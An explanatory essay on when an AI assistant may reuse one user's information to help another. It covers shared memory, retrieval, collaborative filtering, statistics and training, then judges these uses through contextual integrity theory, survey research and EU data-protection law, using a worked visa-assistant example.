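# When an AI assistant may use what it learned from other users

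## How information from one user reaches another

An AI assistant uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, to answer questions and carry out tasks. A popular assistant serves millions of people, and what one of them tells it can help it serve the next. If fifty people have struggled with the same tax form, for example, the assistant could use what it learned from them to spare the next person the same trouble. But those fifty people may also have mentioned a diagnosis or a debt, without thinking about later users. Privacy theory, data-protection law and engineering all bear on when an assistant may carry information from one user to another. Engineering matters because much depends on the route the information takes.

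The source user is the person whose interaction with the assistant supplied the information. The receiving user is the person the assistant is helping when it uses that information. A cross-user use is any use of a source user's information to help a receiving user, even if the receiving user never sees the information.

Suppose a firm runs an assistant that helps 2,000 people apply for visas. After some months, the assistant has learned three things from them. The first is about procedure, that the online application form rejects hyphenated surnames. The second is a statistic, that 21 applicants who work for the same employer have asked about asylum, the protection a state gives to people who face persecution at home. The third is a personal fact, that one applicant, named in the records, is seeking asylum.

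Each of these could reach another applicant through any of five channels, which differ in what the operator stores, who can trigger its reuse, and how effective deletion is.

### Shared memory

A shared memory is a store of notes or past sessions that an assistant saves while helping one user and can read while helping another. After a submission fails, for example, the visa assistant might note that the surname field rejects hyphens, then find that note when the next applicant opens the form.

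Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, describe a system of this kind called ShareMem. It keeps "experiences", which are reusable procedures plus a reminder of which personal requirements to check, apart from "preferences", which are one user's actual requirements. After a session, a language model compares what happened with up to five similar notes in the source user's own collection, and adds, replaces or removes notes there. The edits that survive this step go on to a second one, where a model decides what to change in the pool that everyone shares. When a receiving user asks for something, the system ranks that user's own experiences and the shared ones together and gives the model at most five. Preferences come only from the receiving user's own store. The software fixes the user's identity for that lookup, so the model cannot request anyone else's.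 (On a test of web navigation the sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over memory kept per user.)

Two barriers protect the source user here. The identity lock on preferences is the stronger one because it is ordinary code. The other is an instruction telling the model to keep personal details out of the shared procedures by replacing specific values with general slots, which a model can do badly. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a way to test for such failures. The researchers plant private facts in a user's working files, for instance in a half-filled loan application with a neutral file name, and let the agent (an assistant that acts in several steps) come across them while doing something else. They then look for each fact in the session record that goes to the memory writer, in the user's own memory, and in other users' memories. They use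 survey answers to determine which facts count as private for each person, so the same kind of fact may be shareable for one user and private for another.

Any user can cause a shared note to be reused by asking for something similar, usually without knowing that the note exists. In ShareMem, deleting a note from the source user's collection does not necessarily delete its counterpart in the shared pool. An applicant who wiped their own history could therefore leave the rule about hyphens in the pool, which would be mostly harmless unless the note still contained a name.

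### Retrieval from pooled records

Retrieval means finding stored text relevant to a request and adding it to the model's input. The usual method converts the request and each stored passage into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and fetches the few passages closest to the request. Shared memory also relies on retrieval, but the assistant has first condensed each session into a note. An operator who pools transcripts, uploaded documents and support tickets is storing the original words, including any names.

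In such a pool, the passage that best matches one user's question may belong to another user. A visa applicant who asks about claiming asylum after losing a sponsored job could, without meaning to, pull up the named applicant's account of doing so. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues traced disclosure between synthetic users to this cause. Any one of three measures prevented it: separate stores for separate users, a filter on who owns each record, or an ownership check on the retrieved text. This evidence suggests that leaks through pooled retrieval come from a missing check rather than from the technique itself.

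Deletion works fairly well here, since a record that is gone from the store cannot come back in a search, but copies of its contents may remain. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to governing it or giving it up. One property they want such systems to preserve is "deletion propagation", meaning that a deletion also reaches whatever the system derived from the deleted record. If the visa assistant has already summarized the applicant's transcript, deleting only the transcript leaves the summary in place.

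### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends to one person what people with similar records chose. Online shops made it familiar. It needs no understanding of the items at all, only a table of who picked what. Suppose four applicants have opened some of the visa assistant's four guides:

| | Bank letters | Sponsor forms | Interview practice | Asylum legal aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
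| Ana | opened | opened | | opened |
| Ben | opened | opened | | |
| Chen | | | opened | |
| Dina | opened | | opened | |

The assistant is choosing a guide to suggest to Ben. It can measure the similarity between two people by dividing the number of guides both have opened by the number at least one of them has opened. Ben and Ana share two guides out of three, so their similarity is 2/3. Ben and Dina share one out of three, so theirs is 1/3. Ben and Chen share none, so theirs is 0. The assistant then scores each guide Ben has not opened by adding up his similarity to each person who has opened it. Asylum legal aid gets 2/3 from Ana, while interview practice gets 1/3 from Dina and nothing from Chen, so the assistant recommends asylum legal aid.

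Ben gets that suggestion only because of Ana's record, though it doesn't name her and he may have no interest in asylum. If Ana deletes her record and the operator recalculates, the asylum guide drops to zero and Ben sees interview practice instead. With thousands of users, one person's record would rarely change a result this much, but it can for rare items, which are often the sensitive ones.

The operator stores either the table or a compressed version that a program has learned from it. One user's data affects another's recommendations when their records are similar. Deleting a row changes later recommendations only after the operator recalculates, and until then a learned version still reflects the deleted row.

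### Statistics over many conversations

An operator can also count conversations. The figure of 21 applicants comes from labelling each conversation with a topic and an employer, then adding them up. The count includes no one's words, and an assistant could use it to answer a question such as "do other people at my company ask about this?"

*Clio* (2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside analysis, summarizes the steps. A language model extracts short descriptions from each chat and is instructed to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards the small ones. Another model summarizes each remaining cluster from a random sample of its contents. An auditing model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers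 such as names.

A system that drops clusters of fewer than 50 chats would never report the visa statistic, because twenty-one applicants with one chat each would fall below that threshold. *CLIOPATRA* gives this threshold as an example, and *Clio* requires a minimum number of separate accounts as well as conversations. Such a rule is a practical safeguard, but it doesn't formally guarantee privacy. *Clio* explains that formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, are hard to apply to rich written summaries.

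The operator decides who can trigger the reuse of a statistic. Clio serves analysts, and its findings reach other users only if somebody publishes them or builds them into a product. A source user has little control over a statistic once it has been compiled. The user's chat may be deleted, but nobody recalculates a published total because one person closed an account.

### Training on chats

Training on chats changes the model itself. The company collects conversations, filters them, and uses them to adjust the many numbers that determine what the model produces. The new model has no notes or transcripts of those chats to look up. The changes affect everyone who uses it, whatever they ask, and ordinarily no one can trace a given answer to the chat that shaped it.

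According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and the company first takes steps to reduce personal information in the data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company also trains on chats from users who allow it, after detaching the chats from the user's ID and using tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. The same page explains that models learn general patterns and do not consult the original text afterwards. That description is accurate, but a model may still be able to repeat something it saw in training. Anthropic also trains Claude not to disclose personal data that training may have captured, which suggests that such capture can happen. The visa assistant is much more likely to retain a quirk of the form that appears in hundreds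 of chats than one applicant's asylum claim, mentioned once.

Deletion is least effective when information passes between users through model training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat is excluded from future training but remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Turning off the training setting has the same limit, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

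### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do in late 2026

The main consumer assistants tie memory to the account. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that OpenAI and Anthropic link each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier, so other users cannot reach it. Google's Gemini personalises its answers from the user's own past chats. A person who tells ChatGPT about an asylum claim should therefore not expect its memory feature to reveal the claim to a stranger. Training, which has separate settings, is the main way information passes from one customer to another by design.

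People may not realise how much these memories hold. ChatGPT's began in April 2024 as a list of notes, and users could add to it by asking ChatGPT to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on chat history since April 2025, and a more capable version arrived in 2026. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from a group of 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Users had explicitly asked for a memory operation in only 4% of cases. About 28% of the entries held personal data as European law defines it, and 7% held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. The last two figures are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators about three-quarters of the time.

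The contents of an assistant's memory matter for other users because they can be used to train models. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use remembered information and chats from personal accounts to improve its models while the training setting is on. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and training as separate settings, and turning one off doesn't change the other.

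Anthropic says users choose whether to allow training, a policy it introduced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The option is on at signup, however, and new users have to switch it off, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Allowing training also lets Anthropic keep the data longer, in de-identified form for up to five years. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* sets stricter limits for memory. The feature is on by default for consumer plans, but it leaves out sensitive topics unless the user asks to include them, and it never saves immigration status, even on request. That presumably covers an asylum claim, but the chat in which the user mentioned it still exists and can still be used for training.

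Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a setting called Keep activity controls whether Google trains models on a user's chats. When it is on, Google uses saved chats to develop its services, including by training models, and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. No Gemini setting stops Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services, so information from one user can still reach others in statistical form.

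| | ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Claude, from Anthropic | Gemini, from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default for Free, Plus and Pro | "Help improve our AI models", on at signup unless the user changes it | "Keep activity" |
| What can feed training with the setting off | Conversations on which the user gives feedback; sessions in special Trusted Access programmes | Feedback; chats flagged for safety review | Feedback, along with the last 24 hours of chats |
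| What survives deleting a chat | Any separate saved memory made from it | Memory entries made from it; its part in models already trained | Copies that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
| Chat that stays out of memory and training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

These settings apply to consumer products. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business products or its API, the interface through which other firms build on its models, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services. The visa firm would probably build on a service like these, so its applicants' chats would not train the supplier's model by default. Any information that passed from one applicant to another would then go through data stores the firm itself had set up.

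### Accidents

Sometimes one user's information reaches another through a software fault. In March 2023, over nine hours, ChatGPT showed some users other people's data, including names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a software engineering blog post on tianpan.co, traces the leak to a library used by the application, whose own code was correct. ChatGPT's servers reused a pool of connections to a cache, a fast temporary store. When a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply could stay in the connection, and the next request to use that connection received the previous user's reply. The leak did not involve training or a memory feature, which ChatGPT did not yet have.

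*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests on MemClaw, a live service that stores memories for groups of agents. The service deliberately let groups share memories, but its rules required an agent to have trust level 2 to read another group's entries. Through an oversight, the code for fetching an entry by its ID checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer, so an agent at level 1 could read another group's entry if it had the ID. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 repeat attempts failed.

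An operator needs to justify sharing information between users only if it chose to share it. The 2023 leak was an accident, so it called for repairing the fault and notifying the people affected. When a memory system passes a note from one applicant to another as its designers intended, the operator has chosen to share that information and should explain why.

### Three ways a cross-user use can go wrong

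When an assistant uses what it learned from one user in answering another, it may disclose that information. For example, a visa assistant might tell one applicant that another, whom it names, is seeking asylum. The first applicant now knows something the other told only the assistant, and no later correction can undo that. Even without a name, a job title and a home town are often enough to identify someone.

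An assistant's use of what it learned from other users can let someone guess facts about one of them, even if it names nobody. Suppose the employer in the example has 24 staff who use the assistant, and a colleague learns that 21 of them asked about asylum. The colleague can guess that any one of the 24 asked, with a seven in eight chance of being right. If 900 staff used the assistant, the colleague would learn very little about any of them from the same count. The harm therefore depends on how many staff use the assistant, which its answer may not mention. Asking about asylum is not the same as seeking it, but a manager who hears the figure may not make that distinction.

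An assistant can also misapply what it learned from one user when helping another, which harms the user who receives the information and not the one who supplied it. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-user contamination" for cases where the assistant reapplies something that was valid for one user to another without considering whether it still holds. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an assistant might learn from one user that a consulate's form rejects hyphens in surnames. Sharing that rule poses no privacy problem, but another consulate's form may accept hyphens and compare the surname with the passport character by character. If an applicant to the second consulate follows the assistant's advice and drops the hyphen, the name they submit won't match their passport.

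## Judging whether the use fits the setting in which the information was given

Disclosure and guessing both harm the source user, and in both cases the information has reached someone the source user never had in mind. Contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that deals most directly with this problem, holds that information about people should move according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it. Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which argues that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public places.

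The theory suits AI assistants because it does not equate privacy with secrecy. On Nissenbaum's account, a visa applicant loses no privacy when her lawyer sends her papers to the immigration office, because she gave the lawyer the papers for that purpose. She would lose some if privacy meant stopping information from moving. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum observes that people who talk of trading privacy for convenience or security usually assume that it does mean this.

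### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes any flow of personal information by five parameters. Suppose an applicant tells an immigration lawyer that she fled persecution.

- The data subject is the person the information is about, here the applicant.
- The sender is whoever passes it on, here also the applicant.
- The recipient is whoever gets it, here the lawyer.
- The information type is what kind of fact it is, here the grounds of an asylum claim.
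- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, here that the lawyer will keep it confidential.

A change to any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. If the lawyer tells the next client instead, the disclosure is obviously wrong, even though the fact is the same. Nissenbaum's own example is a street camera, which removes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because the people it films can't see who is watching them. This is a change even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could already see those people, because they could see the passer-by too.

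Consent is the best-known transmission principle, but there are many others, including notice, legal duty, sale and confidence. The consent need not come from the data subject. Nissenbaum cites a US health-privacy rule that lets patients see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist has approved it. She objects to treating the subject's consent as the whole of privacy. One reason, which she gives in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), is that a request for consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. This applies strongly to assistants, because an applicant who accepts the visa assistant's terms in January doesn't know what she will tell it in March, or who will be using it in June.

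Norms stated in terms of the five parameters can be precise enough for a computer to check messages against them. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity: Framework and Applications* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) showed this by writing norms in a formal logic that can refer to past and future events. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. A message is acceptable when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. The visa firm could write a positive norm that the assistant may tell applicants how a form works, and a negative norm that it may reveal a person's asylum claim only if that person agreed beforehand. Software could then test each message against both, but it could not determine whether the firm had chosen the right norms.

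### From comparison to verdict

Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Yan Shvartzshnaider set out the current version of the procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. The evaluator identifies the social setting, describes the flow by its five parameters, finds the norms that govern such flows in that setting, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis stops there. If it departs from one, there is a breach, which is only an apparent violation. If no norm covers the flow, they call this a lacuna. Both breaches and lacunas lead to further evaluation.

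That evaluation covers the interests of the people affected, then moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the setting itself. This last part most distinguishes the theory from an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. In Nissenbaum's medical example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which puts other people's health at risk as well as their own. Confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of medicine, regardless of whether a particular patient wants it. By the same reasoning, Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to pass information to public health officials even if the patient objects, so that the officials can trace a toxic chemical or contain an infection.

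For the visa assistant, the setting is immigration advice. Lawyers and advisers did this work long before software did, so it already has norms to compare with. The table describes what would happen if the assistant passed each of the three items to another applicant.

| | The form rejects hyphens | 21 people at one employer asked about asylum | A named applicant is seeking asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
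| Data subject | Nobody, once the note has lost the surname | The 21, and perhaps their colleagues | The named applicant |
| Sender | The firm, through its assistant | The firm, through its assistant | The firm, through its assistant |
| Recipient | Anyone filling in the form | Anyone who asks, including a colleague or manager | Another applicant |
| Information type | How an official form works | How common a sensitive question is in one workplace | An asylum claim |
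| Transmission principle | Shared freely, as professional know-how | Shared without the 21 knowing | Shared without consent, after being given in confidence |
| Compared with the norms of immigration advice | Conforms | No clear norm | Breach |
| Verdict | Share it | Withhold it from other applicants | Withhold it |

Advisers have long used what they learn about a form from one client to help the next. Clients expect this, and experience is part of what they pay for. So using the rule about hyphens fits the setting in which the assistant learned it, provided the note no longer contains the surname that caused the error.

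Disclosing the named applicant's claim does not fit the setting in which she gave the information, and the further evaluation does not justify it. The receiving user gains almost nothing from the name, since a general guide to asylum would help just as much. The applicant could lose her job, and her relatives at home could be in danger. Disclosure would also undermine the purpose of the setting, because applicants who expect the assistant to repeat what they say will leave out the persecution, and an asylum application without it will probably fail. The verdict would change if the applicant had asked the firm to put her in touch with others in her position, because the transmission principle would then be her own request.

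The count of 21 is harder to judge. An adviser might remark that many clients ask about asylum, but human advisers rarely have exact figures for one workplace, so existing practice gives little guidance. Sharing the figure could help an applicant at the same company, who might be relieved to learn that others have asked. But the figure may also reach the employer, who has power over people whose right to stay may depend on their jobs. Fear of exposure would also discourage honest questions, just as it would with the named claim. On balance, the assistant should not give the figure to other applicants.

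The firm could still use what it knows by changing one of the parameters. It could change the information type, so that the assistant tells applicants that many of its 2,000 users ask about asylum, without naming an employer. It could also change the recipient to a labour inspector bound to confidentiality. If the 21 had asked because their employer was threatening to withdraw its sponsorship, the inspector could intervene, and the case for telling the inspector would resemble Nissenbaum's case for telling health officials.

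### Where assistants strain the five parameters

The count also shows that it can be hard to say who the data subject is. If only 24 of the employer's staff use the assistant, a colleague who hears the figure will also suspect the three who never asked. Those three are data subjects too, although they told the assistant nothing about asylum, and the other 21 cannot consent on their behalf. A sensible rule is to treat anyone the recipient could learn something about as a data subject.

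Nissenbaum discusses a closely related problem, in which a company infers new facts from ones it already holds. Her best-known example is the US retailer Target, which analysed shopping records to identify pregnant customers. She argues that an inferred fact needs its own evaluation, because being able to infer something does not make it right to do so. She therefore rejects the common company argument that holding purchase records legitimately permits any use of what can be inferred from them. By the same reasoning, a statistic drawn from the visa firm's 21 conversations is not acceptable merely because each conversation was.

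The assistant's role is awkward too, since it receives information from one applicant and sends it to another. Participants at a research meeting in June 2026 worried that calling software an "agent" hides who is acting and whose interests the software serves (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*). The simplest remedy is to list the firm as both recipient and sender, and to judge the two flows separately. The applicant's message to the firm is plainly acceptable, but that doesn't settle whether the firm may send the information on.

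*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) makes a similar point about assistants that remember. It uses the term "contextual migration" for moving legitimately held information from one context to another with different norms, as when health details a user gave for medical advice turn up in the same user's professional work. Sharing between users differs from that example because the information reaches another person, even if the subject stays the same. Both visa applicants are talking about visas, so a filter that looked only for a change of subject would miss the transfer. To catch it, engineers would need to check who receives the information.

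Sometimes no fact reaches the receiving user. When collaborative filtering led the assistant to suggest the asylum guide to Ben because of Ana's record, he learned nothing about her that he could state. The firm used her record, but the five parameters describe transfers of information, not uses of it. Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the formal version, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. The case for it is strong for assistants, because without it the theory would offer little basis for judging an assistant that lets one person's confidences shape its advice to another but never repeats them.

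A norm of confidence between client and lawyer works because both know about it, but a source user may not know that the assistant is keeping a record, let alone that the record could serve other people. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) notes that the ChatGPT users Dash and colleagues studied had rarely asked it to remember anything, yet 35% of them had health-related information in memory. It would be a mistake to read their silence as permission. If a source user could not have foreseen the recipient, the fair starting point is the norm for the relationship they thought they were in.

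### Are the norms too unsettled to use?

The philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that contextual integrity fails for technologies that upset the norms themselves. While old norms are collapsing and new ones are still forming, an evaluator has no settled norms to use for comparison. Prégent thinks borrowing norms from a similar-looking setting is illegitimate by the theory's own logic, since Nissenbaum holds that norms belong to the setting that produced them.

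Prégent's example is web search. Nissenbaum had compared search engines with public libraries, which keep readers' records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. But newspapers and television are also public sources of information, and an evaluator who started from them might see nothing wrong with tracking searches. Even an evaluator who started from libraries would have to choose between librarians' own code, which requires confidentiality, and the USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, which gave the government access to borrowing records. Prégent worries that someone with an interest in the outcome could choose the comparison that produces it. If that comparison were lenient enough, nobody would flag the practice, so the moral evaluation would never take place.

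Nissenbaum answers part of this. She accepts that an evaluator sometimes cannot find the relevant norms, but says the evaluator can then map the flow of information and consider interests, values and purposes directly. The category of lacuna makes this step part of the procedure. Prégent doubts that this helps, because a disruptive technology unsettles a setting's values along with its norms. She also cites the sociologist James Rule, who thinks reasonable people would seldom agree on what those values are.

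The objection is stronger against some assistants than others. Prégent herself sees no problem with using existing healthcare norms to judge a virtual assistant that joins a doctor's practice, and the visa assistant is in much the same position. It also helps to check whether the verdict stays the same under several comparisons. Someone could compare the visa assistant to an online forum where applicants swap tips, which is far more open than a lawyer's office. The rule about hyphens would pass there too. The named claim would still fail, because people who post on a forum know they are addressing everyone and can choose a pseudonym. The verdict on the count is less certain, since forum members might happily run a poll on the same question.

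Prégent's criticism applies more strongly to a general-purpose assistant. One person may use it in one evening to draft a contract, ask about a rash and complain about a brother. People usually do these things with a lawyer, a doctor or a friend, but the operator can't tell which of those settings the user had in mind. For such an assistant, the theory gives clear answers in extreme cases, but evaluators have to rely mostly on their own judgment for the wide range of cases in between.

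### Does the theory favour existing practice?

The theory favours established norms, as Nissenbaum acknowledges, and critics have attacked this from two sides. One objection is that an absolute preference for established norms would block useful innovations, including most of what assistants could learn from one user for the benefit of the next. This is easy to answer, because Nissenbaum's preference is only a presumption. She favours established norms because she takes them to be a settled compromise between many interests, but a new practice can overcome the presumption by better serving people, values and the setting's purposes.

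The opposite complaint, that the theory approves bad practices if they are familiar, is more serious. Prégent cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who points out that a technology can reinforce an old injustice without breaking any established norm. Nissenbaum concedes that established practices may simply be those that suit the powerful, and hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation will expose them. But in the procedure as she and Shvartzshnaider now state it, an information flow that conforms to established norms never reaches the evaluation step. Someone has to decide, for reasons outside the procedure, that a familiar norm should be re-examined.

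In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis describes how companies could exploit this if judges applied the theory as law. Abrupt changes would provoke complaints, and judges would often stop them. But a company that changed its practices slowly enough would also shift people's expectations, so each new step would look normal compared with the last. Judges' mistakes would also accumulate in companies' favour, because a company that lost a case could try again with a slightly different practice, while a practice that survived in court would gradually become the norm. The report on the June 2026 meeting describes a related tactic that Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University calls "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes what users expect so that a questionable flow of information appears acceptable.

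This might easily happen with the visa assistant. The firm starts by sharing quirks of the forms. A year later it adds figures for each country, then for each employer, then short "anonymous" stories from past applicants. Each step is small. The best protection is to compare each proposal with what applicants understood when they supplied the information, never with the firm's practice the year before. Diamantis suggests giving priority to one party's view of the setting, such as the data subject's, which would support this comparison. He thinks the theory would lose some of its character as a result, but he also admits that every rival theory may be worse. His evidence is a forecast about court cases, where well-funded companies can out-argue individuals. A firm that honestly wants to know whether it should share something is not in that position.

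### How researchers find the norms

Professional codes record some norms, and long-standing practice reveals others. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating statutes as norms, because it may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train and still violate the stranger's privacy. PrivaCI, a research network devoted to contextual integrity, lists the same error in *CI Washing Bingo*, its collection of common misuses of the theory. According to *Beyond Disclosure*, the legal idea of a purpose also captures only part of what contextual integrity covers.

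For new technologies, researchers mostly ask people, usually through vignette surveys. A vignette is a short story with blanks that a computer fills at random. One for the visa assistant might read: "You told a visa assistant that [the form rejected your surname / you had a debt / you were seeking asylum]. It used this to help [a stranger / a colleague of yours], [with / without] your name. The firm had [asked you first / told you / not told you]." Those blanks yield 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 stories, and each participant rates some of them. Because the computer picks each detail at random, the difference in average rating between stories with the name and stories without it is the effect of including the name. Researchers can use these ratings to learn people's privacy norms even when those people could not explain them.

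### What 300 ChatGPT users thought

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), used this method with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 vignettes in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the data was anonymised, and whether software had removed personally identifying information. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

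They mostly disapproved, with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The researchers then estimated how many points each detail added or took away, adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings overall. Some of their estimates are below.

| Change to the story | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
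| Identifying information left in, instead of removed | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Data not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Sent to an insurance company, instead of a hospital | +0.32 (not significant) | +1.26 (not significant) |
| Used to train future AI models, instead of to improve users' experience with AI | −0.38 (not significant) | +0.54 (not significant) |

Tran and colleagues reasonably conclude that users care about safeguards more than about who receives their data or why, but the safeguards did not change the ratings very much. In one story, a US hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI, with consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying information. The model predicts a rating of about 41 for this story, still on the disapproving side of the midpoint. Without these three protections, the predicted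 rating is only seven and a half points lower, at about 34. An operator who anonymised everything and asked permission could not conclude from these figures that its users approved.

It is surprising that the recipient made no difference, because this seems to contradict the theory. Nissenbaum cites two large vignette studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin, in which people paid attention to all five parameters. The survey had enough participants to detect a large difference between a hospital and an insurer, since its estimates for recipients are accurate to within about two points either way. A more likely explanation is that every recipient in the stories was an outsider. Someone who has been chatting with ChatGPT may find it equally odd for a hospital, a charity or an insurance company to receive the transcript. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing regardless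 of the recipient, or may draw distinctions that the survey didn't include.

Another part of the survey suggests that participants do draw a distinction. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their own chat history to personalise its answers (an average of 62.9 out of 100), but lukewarm about letting that history improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9). The questions differ too much from the vignettes for a strict comparison, but people seem more comfortable when a chatbot uses their information to help them than when the information goes elsewhere.

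None of the vignettes named another user as the recipient, though two of the purposes they gave, training future models and improving people's experience with AI, would benefit other users. People judged these purposes no more favourably than personalised advertising.

### Studies that come closer to other users

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) asked people who they thought could see what they typed into a chatbot, with "Other users of the same chatbot" among the possible answers. It also asked whether they thought the company used their input to build a better version. Both questions measure what people believe happens, which matters because a person who thinks only they can see a chat has not accepted its reuse. Neither question measures what that person would find acceptable.

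*CIDER* (2026) asked participants about everyday situations in which an AI assistant might automatically share information. Participants took different roles across the situations: the person whose assistant shared the information, the person it was about, or the person who received it. They answered yes or no to whether they would be comfortable with each of several wordings of the information. This design suits cross-user use because everyone who uses a shared assistant is sometimes a source user and sometimes a receiving user, and may well feel differently in each role. In *CIDER*, though, a human sender has decided to share something, whereas with the visa assistant the firm decides, and the source user may never hear of it.

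Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise a study in which Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about the software their schools required. The students were generally comfortable with their parents seeing their academic data, but much less comfortable with their peers seeing it. The study is small and concerns a different technology, but it suggests why Tran and colleagues' null result for recipients may not extend to other users. Classmates and colleagues know the person and can act on what they learn in ways a distant research institute usually can't.

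The symposium report also covers a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi about inferences made by AI systems. Participants found it more appropriate to share inferences about a person's present than predictions about their more distant future, particularly on matters of identity or major life events. If an assistant concluded from other applicants' histories that someone would probably claim asylum next year, that would be the kind of prediction participants found less appropriate to share.

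### What stated attitudes cannot show

People's survey answers often differ from their behaviour. In Tran and colleagues' sample, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average participants doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their personal finances. Their stated concern may be shallow, but it is just as likely that they needed help and had nowhere better to ask. In that case, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they accept.

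People can stop resisting a practice and still think it is wrong. The students Chanenson and Chetty studied had to use their schools' software, so their apparent comfort may have been compliance. Shore Ingber and Andalibi found that people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated sharing AI inferences as less appropriate. An operator who counts only complaints or opt-outs will miss this disapproval.

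Even an honest and accurate poll measures preferences, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise researchers who use crowdsourced preferences in place of norms when they test language models. A norm serves the purposes of a particular setting, while a preference may reflect only what suits the person answering. Most applicants have nothing to fear from figures for each employer and might be glad to see them. The few people who would be harmed may be missing from the poll. Tran and colleagues' participants were more often male, Democratic and college-educated than Americans in general, and a sample of 300 US ChatGPT users might not include any asylum seekers.

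## Checking the use against data-protection law

A use that nearly every applicant would approve of can still be illegal, so the visa firm has to check the law separately. If some of its customers live in the European Union, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to the firm even if its office is elsewhere. The text, published on EUR-Lex, regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes storing, consulting, combining, using and disclosing it. When the assistant uses Ana's record to choose a guide for Ben, the firm is processing Ana's data, even though Ben learns nothing about her. The GDPR therefore covers a case that is hard to describe in terms of contextual integrity.

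The firm is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process the data, and it must be able to show that the processing is lawful. It can first ask whether the information is personal data. If it isn't, the firm can stop there. If it is, the firm can then ask, in order, what purpose it stated when it collected the data, whether the new use is compatible with that purpose, what the legal basis is, and whether the data belongs to a specially protected category.

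### Is it personal data?

Personal data is any information relating to a person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles, the firm must consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology. If no such means would work, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

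The rule about hyphens is anonymous once the note no longer contains the surname or any other trace of the applicant. But the chat it came from is still personal data, and reading that chat to write the note counts as processing. The firm therefore needs a justification for making the note, even if it doesn't need one for keeping it.

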